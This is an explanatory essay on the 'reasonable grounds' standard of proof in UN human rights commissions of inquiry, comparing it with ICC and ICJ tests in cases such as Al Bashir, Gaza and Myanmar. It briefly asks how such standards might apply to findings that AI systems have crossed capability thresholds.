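# The "reasonable grounds" standard of proof in UN human rights fact-finding, and whether it suits findings on AI capability thresholds

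## UN commissions of inquiry and what a standard of proof does

A UN commission of inquiry is a temporary body that investigates alleged violations of human rights or of the laws of war and reports its findings to the UN organ or official that set it up. Some commissions are called "fact-finding missions" but do the same work. The Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR) staffs and advises most of them. According to its manual, *Commissions of Inquiry and Fact-Finding Missions* (2015), it had supported or fielded close to 50 since 1992.

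Commissions of inquiry are older than the UN. The Hague Convention of 1899 urged states that could not settle a dispute by diplomacy to appoint a commission to clear up the facts. It limited the commission's report to those facts and left the states free to decide how to respond (Alston 2024, *International Human Rights*). Those commissions dealt with disputes between governments, whereas a modern human rights commission usually investigates what a government or an armed group has done to people, and the government concerned often does not want an investigation. According to Alston, such inquiries became especially common after the Arab uprisings of 2011.

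Several parts of the UN can create a commission of inquiry. The Security Council did so for the former Yugoslavia in 1992 and for Darfur, in western Sudan, in 2004. The Human Rights Council, a body of member states in Geneva, created commissions for Libya and Syria in 2011 and for North Korea in 2013. The Secretary-General set up the commissions on Timor-Leste (2006) and Guinea (2009). The General Assembly and the High Commissioner have occasionally created commissions too.

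Most commissions have three or five members, an odd number so that a vote can settle disagreements. Members are supposed to have a record of independence and some knowledge of human rights law. Occasionally they are famous, like Archbishop Desmond Tutu, who led a mission to Beit Hanoun, in Gaza. They usually serve unpaid but receive travel allowances. A secretariat of investigators, lawyers and analysts does much of the daily work, with forensic or military experts when needed.

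Commissions of inquiry usually have little time. When the Human Rights Council created a commission for Côte d'Ivoire in March 2011, it wanted the report for its June session, which left about six weeks to investigate and write. But the Syria commission, created the same year, was still working three years later.

A commission of inquiry produces a report. Mandates are worded differently, but OHCHR found that commissions have interpreted them in much the same way. They establish what happened, compare it with the applicable law, conclude whether there were violations and, where relevant, who was responsible, and make recommendations. Up to 2015, only the commissions on Guinea and Timor-Leste had published the names of individual suspects. The others put the names on a confidential list for the Secretary-General or the High Commissioner. The Darfur commission said it withheld names because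 it owed the suspects due process, it had no powers of investigation or prosecution, and witnesses needed protection.

A commission's findings are not binding. It cannot convict a general, order a government to pay compensation or oblige the Security Council to act, so its findings matter only through what others do with them. In *Defining the Purposes, Mandates and Outcomes of Fact-Finding Commissions*, Aksenova and Bergsmo (2015) note that the inquiries on the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda led to international criminal tribunals, and that the first, brief mission on Syria led to a commission with a wider mandate. They also observe that the political support a report attracts often decides what becomes of it. A commission therefore depends heavily on being believed, which makes it important how sure its members were that the events they reported took place.

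### Standard, burden, admissibility, corroboration

The standard of proof is how sure a body must be before it states something as a finding. Anyone who makes findings applies some standard, but according to Aksenova and Bergsmo, commissions often did not write theirs down.

The burden of proof determines who must prove a claim, and therefore who loses if the evidence falls short. The International Criminal Court (ICC) is the permanent court in The Hague that tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes. Article 66 of its founding treaty, the *Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court*, places the burden on the Prosecutor, so the accused need not prove anything. A commission has no prosecutor or defendant. It collects the material itself and makes no finding if the material is insufficient.

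Admissibility concerns whether a body may consider a piece of evidence. ICC judges must exclude evidence obtained by violating human rights if the violation casts substantial doubt on its reliability or if admitting it would seriously damage the integrity of the proceedings. Commissions have hardly any rules of this kind. Frédéric Mégret, in an essay that Alston reprints, points out that human rights investigators find the evidence themselves instead of receiving it from opposing parties, so the main question is how much weight to give it. A commission can accept a relief worker's second-hand account, but the account will not count for much by itself.

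Corroboration is support for a piece of information from an independent, reliable source. OHCHR's working rule is that investigators should aim to confirm each piece of information through two further reliable sources, independent of the first. One may be enough if the original source is reliable and has first-hand knowledge. The investigator's own observations can count as corroboration, for example when a man says that guards tortured him and the investigator sees scars that fit his account. In cases of sexual violence and torture, there is often no second source. Investigators may then check whether the details fit what is generally known about the place, the alleged perpetrators and their methods, and whether the incident belongs to a pattern of similar ones.

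This rule applies, in OHCHR's words, "whatever the standard of proof adopted". It governs the quality of the evidence, and how certain the commission must be once it has good evidence is a separate question. Suppose three people who have never met each describe shells landing on a market on the same morning. Their accounts are good corroboration that shells landed, but it may still be very uncertain who fired them and whether the gunners were aiming at the market. Ten more accounts of the explosions would not help much with either question. Corroboration generally makes a conclusion safer, but a commission can't determine whether it is sure enough to publish by counting sources.

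### The standards in order

Lawyers have a handful of standard phrases for "sure enough", ranging from weak to strong. An ordinary household dispute can illustrate all of them.

*Reasonable suspicion* means that reliable material points to a conclusion, but other conclusions remain open. For example, if a tenant finds water dripping through the kitchen ceiling directly under the upstairs neighbour's bathroom, the tenant can reasonably suspect that the neighbour let a bath overflow, although a cracked pipe would explain the leak just as well.

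Then a woman across the landing, who has no quarrel with either of them, says she heard the taps upstairs running for an hour and that the dripping slowed soon after they stopped. The tenant now has *reasonable grounds to believe* that the bath overflowed, even though nobody has looked at the pipe yet. The standard is met when reliable and consistent information would give an ordinarily prudent person reason to believe that something happened.

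A plumber checks the pipe and finds the stretch he can reach sound, though part of it runs behind tiles. It is now more likely than not that the neighbour's bath overflowed. That meets the *balance of probabilities*, the standard a civil court in many legal systems would apply before making the neighbour pay for the ceiling. The caretaker then reports having seen soaked towels all over the neighbour's bathroom floor that evening. The tenant can now fairly claim *clear and convincing evidence*, a standard between the balance of probabilities and the one used in criminal trials.

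Proof *beyond reasonable doubt*, the standard for a criminal conviction, requires the tenant to answer any doubt a sensible person might still raise. Suppose the plumber takes off the tiles and finds the rest of the pipe dry, and the neighbour turns out to have written to a friend that night about forgetting the bath. Someone could still invent another explanation, but not one worth taking seriously.

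Only the balance of probabilities translates naturally into a number, anything above one half. The other standards have no agreed figure. The picture of a ladder also tends to hide a difference of logic, which is that two rival explanations can both be supported by reasonable grounds but cannot both be more likely than not. Before the plumber came, the tenant might have had reasonable grounds for believing that the bath had overflowed and, with a little more information about the age of the building, reasonable grounds for believing that a pipe had cracked too. A body that works on reasonable grounds, as most commissions now do, can therefore make a finding while a plausible alternative remains.

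### The four tests of the International Criminal Court

The ICC has the clearest official ranking of standards of proof, because a case there must meet a higher standard at each stage. The Rome Statute sets them out as follows.

| Stage | Who decides | Test | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening an investigation (article 53) | Prosecutor | Reasonable basis to proceed, which includes a reasonable basis to believe that a crime within the Court's jurisdiction took place | Investigators start work |
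| Arrest warrant or summons (article 58) | Pre-Trial Chamber | Reasonable grounds to believe that the person committed the crime | Arrest, or an order to appear |
| Confirmation of charges (article 61) | Pre-Trial Chamber | Substantial grounds to believe that the person committed the crime | Trial |
| Verdict (article 66) | Trial Chamber | Guilt beyond reasonable doubt | Conviction, with up to 30 years in prison or a life sentence |

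The case of Rodrigo Duterte, the former president of the Philippines, has gone through the later stages in under two years. He faces charges of crimes against humanity over killings in his "war on drugs". According to the ICC's *Situation in the Philippines* (2026), pre-trial judges issued the arrest warrant on 7 March 2025 and unanimously confirmed three counts on 23 April 2026. The trial opened on 30 November with a plea of not guilty, as AFP reported in *Duterte pleads not guilty at start of blockbuster ICC trial* (2026). Judges have found the evidence strong enough first to arrest him and then to try him, but he is still presumed innocent.

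Judges can confuse these tests. In 2009 an ICC Pre-Trial Chamber refused to include genocide in the arrest warrant for Omar Al Bashir, then president of Sudan, because it thought genocidal intent was only one of several reasonable conclusions from the Prosecutor's material. In 2010 the Appeals Chamber held that this was an error and sent the question back. It reasoned that requiring genocidal intent to be the only reasonable conclusion amounts to requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt, which an arrest warrant does not need.

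At each step, the consequences for the person concerned become more serious, and the judges must be more certain before imposing them. The procedural requirements also become stricter. At the confirmation hearing, the Prosecutor may rely on documents and summaries without calling the witnesses, whereas at trial witnesses normally testify in person. Commissions are outside this sequence because nobody is imprisoned on the basis of their reports. But most of them use the phrase "reasonable grounds to believe", which is the exact wording of the ICC's test for an arrest warrant.

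### Too high or too low

A commission that sets its own standard of proof can make a *wrongful finding*, declaring something that is false, or a *missed finding*, failing to declare something that is true. With the same evidence, reducing the risk of one error increases the risk of the other.

A stricter standard of proof leads to fewer false findings but more missed violations. Suppose a commission examines 100 alleged massacres, of which 70 took place. Under a lenient standard, it reports 80, including 14 that did not happen, and misses 4 that did. Under a strict standard, it reports 40, including 1 that did not happen, and misses 31 that did. Better evidence would reduce both kinds of error, but a commission with six weeks and no entry visa cannot count on getting it.

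The argument against a strict standard is that failing to make a finding can also cause harm. When a commission makes no finding, the accused government may well claim, wrongly, that the commission found nothing had happened. Mégret argues that a failure to produce facts can paralyse action, and cites Rwanda and Darfur as places where governments justified doing nothing on the ground that nobody had established that genocide was under way. A trial might eventually establish it, but too late to protect the people at risk.

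A lenient standard puts a report's credibility at risk. Alston explains that a UN report carries more weight than one from even the most credible private organisation because the accused state is a UN member and the commission's members and staff must be independent of every state, which makes a charge of bias harder to sustain. But if one of 67 reported massacres turns out never to have happened, the government has an excuse to dismiss the other 66. Such an error is plausible, because most of the people commissions hear from are neither under oath nor cross-examined. Mégret cites a suggestion that as many as half of the testimonies are unreliable even before international criminal tribunals, where witnesses testify under oath and face cross-examination.

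The same problem arises in the regulation of artificial intelligence, where a *capability threshold* is a defined level of AI ability at which a rule, safeguard or halt is meant to apply, such as the ability to help an amateur make a biological weapon. A *trigger finding* is a declaration that an AI system has met such a threshold, and a *trigger body* is whoever makes it. A trigger body that insists on near-certainty may leave a dangerous system without safeguards. If it acts on weak evidence, it may halt a harmless system, and people may then ignore its next warning.

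## What "reasonable grounds to believe" requires

The commission of inquiry on North Korea explained the phrase in 2014. It would make a finding when it had a reliable body of information, consistent with other material, on which a reasonable and ordinarily prudent person would have reason to believe that an incident or pattern of conduct had occurred. Reliability and consistency concern the quality of the material, so only the prudent-person test addresses how much certainty is enough, and lawyers disagree about how much it requires.

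### The elements of the definition

A *body* of information has to contain more than one item. *Information* is broader than evidence and covers second-hand accounts, satellite images and leaked orders, including material that a criminal court might exclude. Investigators judge an item's reliability by assessing the source (was the person there, and do they have a motive to lie?) separately from the account (is it detailed, and does it change between interviews?).

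How sceptical fact-finders have to be is less clear. The ICC Prosecutor must meet a closely related test before opening an investigation, a "reasonable basis to believe" that a crime took place, and the court's judges have disagreed about what that means. In 2015 Comoros challenged the Prosecutor's refusal to investigate Israel's 2010 raid on a flotilla bound for Gaza, which included a Comorian-flagged ship. A majority of the judges held that she should accept allegations as true unless they were "manifestly false".

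Matthew Cross, an appeals lawyer in the Prosecutor's office, rejects this view in a chapter of Bergsmo and Stahn's *Quality Control in Preliminary Examination* (2018). He argues that the Prosecutor has a duty to evaluate the information, and that the drafters of the Rome Statute deliberately replaced "possible basis" with "reasonable basis" in 1997. Cross's office was a party to the dispute, but his argument is even stronger for commissions of inquiry. Both sides in a war accuse each other of atrocities, and few of the accusations are manifestly false, so a commission that believed them all would soon contradict itself.

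Consistency with other material is a weaker requirement than confirmation by it. A villager's statement that soldiers arrived at dawn may fit everything investigators know about the army's movements, even though nothing else confirms it. Material may also fit several explanations equally well, as when a crater could have come from either side's mortars. Checking for consistency therefore rules out accounts that conflict with the evidence, but does little to help investigators choose among those that remain. The check also works only if the other material includes whatever the accused government has put forward, because a commission that compares its witnesses only with one another will find them consistent more often than it should.

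The test is objective because it refers to an ordinarily prudent person. A commissioner's private conviction is not enough unless the material would also persuade a sensible outsider. That outsider would have to rely on experts for some questions, such as how to interpret a blast pattern or date a mass grave. Prudence may also call for more certainty when a mistake would be more serious. Most people check more carefully before accusing a colleague of theft than before accusing him of lateness. But the definition does not specify whether a prudent person would want more evidence for a finding of genocide than for a finding of looting.

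### Judge Sidhwa's prudent man

The prudent person test goes back to a decision by Judge Rustam Sidhwa of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia on 29 August 1995, when he reviewed the indictment of Ivica Rajić, a Bosnian Croat commander. The tribunal's rules let the Prosecutor issue an indictment on "sufficient evidence to provide reasonable grounds for believing" that a suspect had committed a crime, and Sidhwa explained what this meant. The United Nations' *Report of the International Commission of Inquiry on Darfur to the Secretary-General* (2005) quotes him at length in a footnote.

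According to Sidhwa, reasonable grounds are facts and circumstances that would justify "a reasonable or ordinarily prudent man" in believing that the suspect committed the crime. The facts must raise "a clear suspicion" of guilt. The Prosecutor must have acted with caution, impartiality and diligence, but need not have double-checked every piece of evidence or investigated the crime personally. The evidence "need not be overly convincing or conclusive" if it is enough to justify the belief.

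Sidhwa used "suspicion" and "believe" to explain the same test, although the words express different levels of certainty. A detective can have a clear suspicion of three people at once, but cannot justifiably believe of each that he alone did it. Sidhwa had little need to choose between the two, because the accused would be able to answer the charges at trial.

Ten weeks later, Judge Gabrielle Kirk McDonald of the same tribunal seems to have applied a stricter test when she reviewed the indictment of Dario Kordić. She required a credible case that would be a sufficient basis to convict if the defence did not contradict it. A prosecutor with a clear suspicion and a few supporting documents might meet Sidhwa's test but not McDonald's.

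The Darfur commission cited both judges to illustrate a test for identifying suspects that it thought it lacked the powers to meet, and it adopted a lower one. Nine years later, the North Korea commission used Sidhwa's prudent person to define its own standard. The rest of its definition resembles another of the tribunal's rules, which let a judge order a suspect's provisional detention on "a reliable and consistent body of material" tending to show that the suspect may have committed a crime. The whole definition therefore closely follows tests used early in a criminal case, before the defence has responded.

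Sidhwa did not insist that a prosecutor double-check the material, but OHCHR's corroboration rule calls for a commission's investigators to do so. A commission can therefore gather its material with great care and still apply a lenient standard to the result.

### Above or below 50 per cent

In a study for the Geneva Academy, a research centre for human rights and the law of war, Stephen Wilkinson suggested percentages for the standards of proof, as guidance only. He put reasonable suspicion at 40 per cent, the balance of probabilities at 51 per cent, and the two stricter standards at 60 and 80 per cent. If reasonable grounds lies between reasonable suspicion and the balance of probabilities, it is somewhere between 40 and 51 per cent. Nobody can tell 43 per cent from 52 per cent by reading witness statements, so the figures are useful mainly because applying them requires deciding whether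 the standard is above or below 50 per cent.

The international lawyer Marko Milanovic considers the ICC's arrest-warrant test a deliberately low standard, generally regarded as equivalent to reasonable suspicion and well below likelihood. Cross notes that opinions differ on whether the test equals reasonable suspicion. But on the similar test for opening an investigation, he maintains that a reasonable basis for doubting a fact does not matter if there is also a reasonable basis for believing it. The judges who authorised the ICC's Kenya investigation in 2010 likewise held that the Prosecutor's information "certainly need not point towards only one conclusion".

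These views support reading the standard as *one of the reasonable conclusions*. On this reading, a finding meets the standard if a sensible person could draw it from the material, even if another sensible person could draw a different one. A stricter reading requires that, after considering the other possibilities, it is *reasonable to conclude* that the event happened. Having a reason to believe something does not always justify believing it. For example, a wet pavement is a reason to believe that it rained, but it is not reasonable to conclude that it rained if a street-cleaning lorry has just gone by.

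Suppose an explosion kills twenty people in a hospital courtyard. A commission estimates a 45 per cent chance that the army shelled the hospital, a 35 per cent chance that a rebel rocket fell short, and a 20 per cent chance that fuel in the courtyard caught fire. It has reliable and consistent material supporting each explanation.

If the commission's conclusion only has to be one of several reasonable ones, it can find that the army shelled the hospital, even though there is a 55 per cent chance that something else happened. It could also use the same evidence to find that the rebels did it. If the commission instead asks whether it is reasonable to conclude that the army was responsible, the answer should be no, because a prudent person who thinks the army probably did not do it will not believe that it did. The finding fails on the balance of probabilities for the same reason.

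Under the *only reasonable inference* rule, a body may infer a fact from indirect evidence only if no other reasonable explanation remains. Suppose the commission finds shell fragments that raise the probability that the army shelled the hospital to 70 per cent, leaving 20 per cent for a rocket and 10 per cent for a fuel fire. The army is now more likely than not to be responsible, but the commission still cannot infer this, because the other two explanations are reasonable. Radar records of outgoing fire might then reduce them to remote possibilities of 2 and 1 per cent. The table shows the result of each test for the claim that the army shelled the hospital.

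| Test | Army 45, rocket 35, fuel 20 | Army 70, rocket 20, fuel 10 | Army 97, rocket 2, fuel 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the reasonable conclusions | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Reasonable to conclude | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Balance of probabilities | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Only reasonable inference | Fail | Fail | Pass |

Both readings of "reasonable grounds" have problems. If it means that a conclusion must be reasonable all things considered, it is hard to distinguish from the balance of probabilities, although lawyers treat the two as different standards. If it means that a conclusion need only be one of several reasonable ones, a commission may declare that something happened when it thinks it probably did not. That is tolerable in an application for an arrest warrant, where the applicant claims only that there is a case to answer, but readers of a commission's report generally take it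 as an account of what happened. A commission could avoid the worst results by adopting only the best-supported explanation as its finding and naming the alternatives, but the definition does not require this.

The level of certainty also depends on which proposition the commission is testing. Cross points out that a standard of proof applies to the legal elements of a crime, not to each piece of evidence in isolation. Most crimes have several elements. If a commission is 70 per cent sure of each of three independent elements, it is only 34 per cent sure that all three are present. Elements are seldom independent, so the real figure would usually be higher, but a commission that checks them one by one can still be less certain of the crime than of any single element.

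For similar reasons, a finding about a named person is harder to support than a finding about an event, even under the same standard. To make a finding about a person, the commission needs evidence of who did what and how, in addition to evidence of what happened to the victims. Cross notes that evidence connecting a suspect to a crime is often the hardest kind to obtain.

### The only-reasonable-inference rule

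The only-reasonable-inference rule comes from criminal trials. In the Čelebići case, appeal judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal had to decide without direct evidence whether Hazim Delić had taken part in beating a victim. They held that his guilt had to be the only reasonable conclusion from the circumstances. This follows from the requirement of proof beyond reasonable doubt, because any reasonable innocent explanation leaves a reasonable doubt.

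The rule therefore has no special connection with genocide. It became famous in genocide cases because genocide requires an intent to destroy a national, ethnical, racial or religious group, in whole or in part, and few governments write that intent down. *Intervening to Make an Inference* (Blanchard, 2026) traces the rule from the tribunal's 2004 appeal judgment in the Krstić case to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court that decides disputes between states. The ICJ requires "fully conclusive" evidence of genocide, which in practice differs little from proof beyond reasonable doubt. *The Meaning of Genocide (Part I)* (Martin, 2026) recounts that Bosnia's case against Serbia met the test only for the massacre at Srebrenica, and that Croatia's case did not meet it at all.

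Barigye, Hendrickse and Todeschini argue in *Genocidal Intent in Armed Conflict* that the rule requires judges to infer that genocidal intent existed, and that this intent can exist alongside other aims. Some lawyers took the rule to mean that genocidal intent must be the perpetrator's only intent, so that a military aim would rule it out. On that reading, the Genocide Convention would mean little in wartime, when every army has military goals.

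Suppose a court thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a general wanted only to destroy a group, a 50 per cent chance that he wanted both to destroy it and to clear its land, and a 20 per cent chance that he wanted only to clear the land. The probability that he had genocidal intent is 80 per cent, because the first two possibilities both include it. The court still could not convict him of genocide, because a wish only to clear the land remains a reasonable explanation.

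States have also complained that the ICJ applies the test to one incident or pattern of conduct at a time. Blanchard agrees that the Court should consider all the evidence together. An attack on one village may have several reasonable explanations, but similar attacks on fifty villages, together with the commanders' speeches, may have only one.

### The warrant for Omar Al Bashir

The ICC's pre-trial judges applied the only-reasonable-inference rule too early when they left genocide out of Omar Al Bashir's arrest warrant in 2009. The Prosecutor had no direct evidence that Al Bashir intended to destroy ethnic groups in Darfur, so he asked the judges to infer it. In its 2005 United Nations report, the Darfur commission had considered genocidal intent but thought instead that the planners of the attacks meant to drive people from their homes, "primarily for purposes of counter-insurgency warfare".

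The Appeals Chamber reversed the pre-trial decision on 3 February 2010. It held, in a passage that Cross quotes, that at the warrant stage "it does not have to be certain" that the person committed the offence. The pre-trial judges reconsidered and in July 2010 issued a second warrant, this time for genocide, because the standard now required only that genocidal intent be one reasonable conclusion, which they had already accepted.

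The outcome is good evidence that "reasonable grounds" at the ICC requires a conclusion to be one of the reasonable ones. But the Appeals Chamber held only that, at the warrant stage, judges may not require it to be the *only* reasonable one. In the hospital example, that holding would rule out a test that blocks a finding at 70 per cent, but it would not settle whether 45 per cent is enough.

### The 2025 finding of genocide in Gaza

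In September 2025 the UN commission of inquiry on the Occupied Palestinian Territory and Israel reported that Israel had committed, and was still committing, genocide in Gaza. Israel rejected the report. The commission said it would use the same standard as in its earlier investigations, "reasonable grounds to conclude". But it later quoted the ICJ's stricter standard and wrote that, "on the basis of fully conclusive evidence", statements by Israeli authorities were direct evidence of genocidal intent. It also wrote that genocidal intent was "the only reasonable inference" from Israel's pattern of conduct. In its conclusions, the commission applied the reasonable grounds standard to the physical acts of genocide and the only-reasonable-inference rule to the intent.

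Milanovic called this internally contradictory. A body that works on reasonable grounds may infer intent even if other reasonable inferences remain, so it doesn't need a rule that forbids this. He argued that if the commission meant to apply a higher standard to intent than to the acts, it should have said so more clearly, and he saw no justification for the difference. His complaint was about method, since he thought the commission was fully entitled to find genocide on the lower standard. He suspected that it had borrowed the ICJ's language to avoid criticism for ignoring the Court's case law. He also objected to any suggestion that genocide needs more proof than war crimes or crimes against humanity.

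The best defence of the commission is that a standard of proof is a minimum, so a commission can require reasonable grounds for everything it publishes and still report that its evidence on one point is much stronger. The commission also had a practical reason to do this for intent. South Africa had already brought a genocide case against Israel before the ICJ, where the judges would ask whether any inference other than genocidal intent was reasonable.

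This defence answers the charge of contradiction, because any conclusion that is the only reasonable inference also satisfies reasonable grounds. But the report is still unclear. Martin observes that debates about genocide conflate the standard of proof, the rule for drawing inferences and the meaning of intent. The commission conflated the first two, and left readers to work out how sure it was of genocide as a whole. A finding of genocide requires both the acts and the intent, so it cannot be more certain than the less certain of the two. The commission claimed only reasonable grounds for the acts, so it claimed no more than that for genocide, however strong its evidence of intent. It could have avoided most of the confusion by explaining this in one sentence.

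### The ICJ's ruling on Myanmar

On 19 November 2026 the ICJ ruled that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya minority during a military operation in 2017, as ABC News reported in *In a landmark judgment, top UN court says Myanmar committed genocide* (2026). Six months earlier, Opinio Juris' *From Fact Finding to Fact Proving at the ICJ* (2026) had described the Court's approach to evidence as "structurally designed to make genocide findings institutionally rare". The judges kept that approach in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026). They applied the only-reasonable-inference test and spent 25 paragraphs on whether other inferences could explain Myanmar's conduct.

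*The Only Reasonable Inference* (Klamberg, 2026) reports that the judges agreed that genocidal intent must be the only reasonable inference but need not be the only intent. They disagreed about which inferences the evidence allowed. *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (Milanovic, EJIL: Talk!, 2026) reports that they split 9 to 6, mainly over the proof of intent. That margin is awkward because the test is met only if no other reasonable explanation remains. *Gambia v. Myanmar* (Cohen and Shany, 2026) criticises the ruling for making it hard to distinguish genocide from ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. The distinction is hard to draw because an army that wanted only to expel the Rohingya would have done many of the same things.

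A UN fact-finding mission had investigated the same operation using the "reasonable grounds" standard. Milanovic writes in EJIL: Talk! that the Court reaffirmed its demand for fully conclusive evidence and thought the mission's lower standard called for some caution. But it found the mission's methods rigorous, and on the whole more credible than those of similar sources it had relied on in earlier cases. The judges could therefore use the mission's work as evidence, but they had to decide for themselves whether genocidal intent was the only reasonable inference.

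## The standards commissions used from 1992 to 2014

The UN organs that created commissions of inquiry told them what to investigate but generally did not set a standard of proof, so each commission chose its own. Between 1992 and 2014, their choices ranged from reasonable suspicion to nearly the standard used in criminal trials.

Commissions also differed in what they applied the standard to. A commission can make findings about an incident (soldiers killed eleven people in a village), a pattern (soldiers attacked villages across the region in the same way) or a named person (a particular colonel gave the order). Some commissions stated a test for only one of these, which makes their standards easy to misread.

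The table lists what each body required. Few of them used the usual legal terms, so the last column is often an interpretation.

| Body | Stated requirement | Kind of finding | Nearest standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yugoslavia experts, 1992–94 | No general standard | Incidents and patterns | Varied |
| El Salvador, 1993 | At least "sufficient" evidence, with "substantial" and "overwhelming" as higher grades | Incidents and patterns, with a stricter test of reliability for named persons | Balance of probabilities as a minimum |
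| Darfur, 2005 | Reliable material tending to show that a person may reasonably be suspected | Named persons, on a sealed list | Reasonable suspicion |
| Timor-Leste, 2006 | Reasonable suspicion | Named persons, published | Reasonable suspicion |
| Gaza, 2009 | Enough credible and reliable information to make a finding | Incidents and patterns | Unclear, but below the criminal standard |
| Guinea, 2009 | Sufficient grounds to presume responsibility | Named persons, published | Reasonable suspicion or reasonable grounds |
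| Congo mapping exercise, 2010 | Reasonable suspicion | Incidents | Reasonable suspicion or reasonable grounds |
| Gaza flotilla, 2010 | Preponderance and quality of evidence, so that all members "felt sure" | One incident and its aftermath | Close to beyond reasonable doubt |
| Libya, 2011 | None stated | Incidents and patterns | Unclear |
| Libya, 2012 | Balance of probabilities | Whether a violation occurred | Balance of probabilities |
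| Syria, November 2011 | Reasonable suspicion | Incidents | Reasonable suspicion or reasonable grounds |
| Syria, 2012 | Reasonable grounds to believe | Incidents, with a separate test for patterns | Reasonable grounds |
| North Korea, 2014 | Reasonable grounds, judged by an ordinarily prudent person | Incidents and patterns | Reasonable grounds |

### Yugoslavia and El Salvador

The commission of experts on the former Yugoslavia does not seem to have adopted a general standard of proof. It had less need of one after May 1993, when the Security Council created a tribunal that would test the commission's evidence at trial.

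Instead, the experts indicated how sure they were case by case. In Prijedor, a district of north-western Bosnia, Serb forces had killed or expelled much of the non-Serb population. The experts' final report in 1994 said these were unquestionably crimes against humanity and that a court was likely to confirm genocide as well. The tribunal later convicted several people of crimes against humanity in Prijedor, but no one of genocide there. The experts had expressed less confidence in the prediction that failed, which is some evidence that their informal grading was useful.

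El Salvador's Commission on the Truth made its grading explicit. The peace agreements between the government and the FMLN guerrillas had created this UN-backed commission and given it six months to investigate 12 years of violence. It collected testimony from 2,000 direct sources about more than 7,000 victims, and reported in 1993. It promised to specify how certain it was of its finding in each case, using three grades:

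- *Sufficient evidence* meant more evidence for the finding than against it.
- *Substantial evidence* meant very solid evidence for the finding.
- *Overwhelming evidence* meant conclusive or highly convincing evidence.

If the evidence was less than sufficient, the commission made no finding.

The lowest grade resembles the balance of probabilities, but its definition alone does not guarantee that a finding is more likely true than not. If one unreliable witness accuses a sergeant and nobody defends him, there is more evidence against him than for him, yet he may well be innocent. To address this, the commission had rules against relying on a single witness for any fact it needed and against basing a finding on second-hand accounts alone.

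Grading let the commission publish a serious conclusion without overstating it. For example, it reported substantial evidence that Colonel René Emilio Ponce, who was defence minister by the time the report came out, had ordered the killing of the Jesuit priest Ignacio Ellacuría in 1989. With a single standard, the commission would have had to either accuse him without qualification or leave him out.

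The commission was less clear about how sure it had to be before naming someone. It said it applied "a stricter test of reliability" to individuals and named them only when "absolutely convinced". But in *FMLN violence*, a part of the report on killings by the guerrillas, it found "sufficient proof" that a commander known as Amadeo had ordered the execution of a mayor. If "sufficient" had its defined meaning, the commission needed only more evidence for this than against it, which is a much lower standard than absolute conviction. Perhaps the stricter test applied to the quality of the sources and not the strength of the conclusion. The same chapter also refers to "full evidence" that guerrillas abducted another mayor, although "full" was not one of the three grades. That may be a matter of translation, but readers can rely on the grades only if the report uses them consistently.

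OHCHR did not count El Salvador among the commissions that published names, presumably because it was a truth commission created by a peace agreement.

### Darfur's test for suspects

The Darfur commission had to investigate reported violations, decide whether they included genocide, identify the perpetrators and propose ways to hold them accountable. It chose a different method for each task. According to its United Nations report, it took "an approach proper to a judicial body" when classifying the facts under criminal law, but it discussed a standard of proof only when identifying perpetrators.

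For that task, it required a reliable body of material, consistent with other verified circumstances, tending to show that a person "may reasonably be suspected of being involved" in a crime. In a footnote, it called this standard "even lower" than the Yugoslavia tribunal's rule for provisional detention, which required material tending to show that the suspect may have committed a crime.

The two similarly worded tests differ in what the material has to show. Suppose a colonel's unit was near a village on the day it burned, and a deserter says that the colonel spoke by radio to the men who burned it. It is reasonable to suspect that the colonel was involved, but the material doesn't yet tend to show that he committed a crime, because he may have been ordering the men to stop. The commission could therefore list him on weaker material than a judge would need to detain him.

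Such a low test was defensible because the commission put the 51 names in a sealed file and recommended that it go to the ICC Prosecutor, who could investigate each suspect afresh. However, the commission described the people on the list inconsistently, calling them "possible suspects" in its account of its methods and "likely suspects" in its summary.

The commission was much more confident about events. It called the displacement of some 1.85 million people within Darfur and into Chad irrefutable, along with the large-scale destruction of villages. It also stated without qualification that the government and the Janjaweed, its allied militias, were responsible for serious violations. It was more guarded about the legal classification, writing that the attacks "may amount to" crimes against humanity, and it reported "credible evidence" of murder and pillage by rebels. None of these conclusions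 depended on its test for suspects. The commission never claimed that reasonable suspicion was enough to find that a massacre had happened, so its report is not a precedent for using that standard to make such a finding.

### From suspects to events

Later bodies nevertheless reused much of the Darfur commission's wording. The first was the commission on Timor-Leste, which investigated the violence that broke out in the capital, Dili, in April and May 2006 after the army split. It called its standard "reasonable suspicion" and defined it in nearly the same terms as the Darfur commission had. It also used the standard to identify individuals but, unlike the Darfur commission, published their names.

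The Timor-Leste commission distinguished between two suspects, and the later outcomes supported the distinction. It recommended prosecuting Rogério Lobato, the former interior minister, for supplying weapons to civilians. It only suspected that Mari Alkatiri, the former prime minister, knew about the weapons, so it recommended further investigation. In 2007 a court in Dili convicted Lobato, while prosecutors dropped the case against Alkatiri for lack of evidence. Two cases prove little about a standard, but they show that a commission working on suspicion can still separate a strong case from a weak one.

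The Guinea commission also published names. On 28 September 2009 soldiers opened fire on an opposition rally in a stadium in Conakry and raped many women. The commission counted 156 people dead or missing and considered it reasonable to conclude that the attacks were crimes against humanity. It found "sufficient grounds for presuming" that several men bore criminal responsibility, including the head of the military government, Moussa Dadis Camara. That is not a standard legal phrase, and it could mean anything from reasonable suspicion to reasonable grounds to believe. A Guinean court convicted Camara of crimes against humanity in 2024, after a trial with far more evidence than the commission could collect in a few weeks.

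OHCHR's 2010 mapping exercise on the Democratic Republic of the Congo applied the Darfur commission's wording to events. It too called its standard "reasonable suspicion", but it required reliable material, consistent with verified circumstances, tending to show that an incident had happened. The team documented 617 violent incidents that took place between 1993 and 2003. It aimed to record the most serious violations as a basis for later investigations, and did not try to establish who was individually responsible.

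This standard is fairly low, but it is stricter than Darfur's, which has the same name. The Darfur commission asked whether somebody could reasonably be suspected, which can be true of an innocent person. The Congo team asked whether its material indicated that the event itself had happened, and it wanted at least two independent sources for each incident. On the most contested question, whether attacks on Hutu refugees were genocide, it said only that some elements could amount to genocide if a competent court found them proven.

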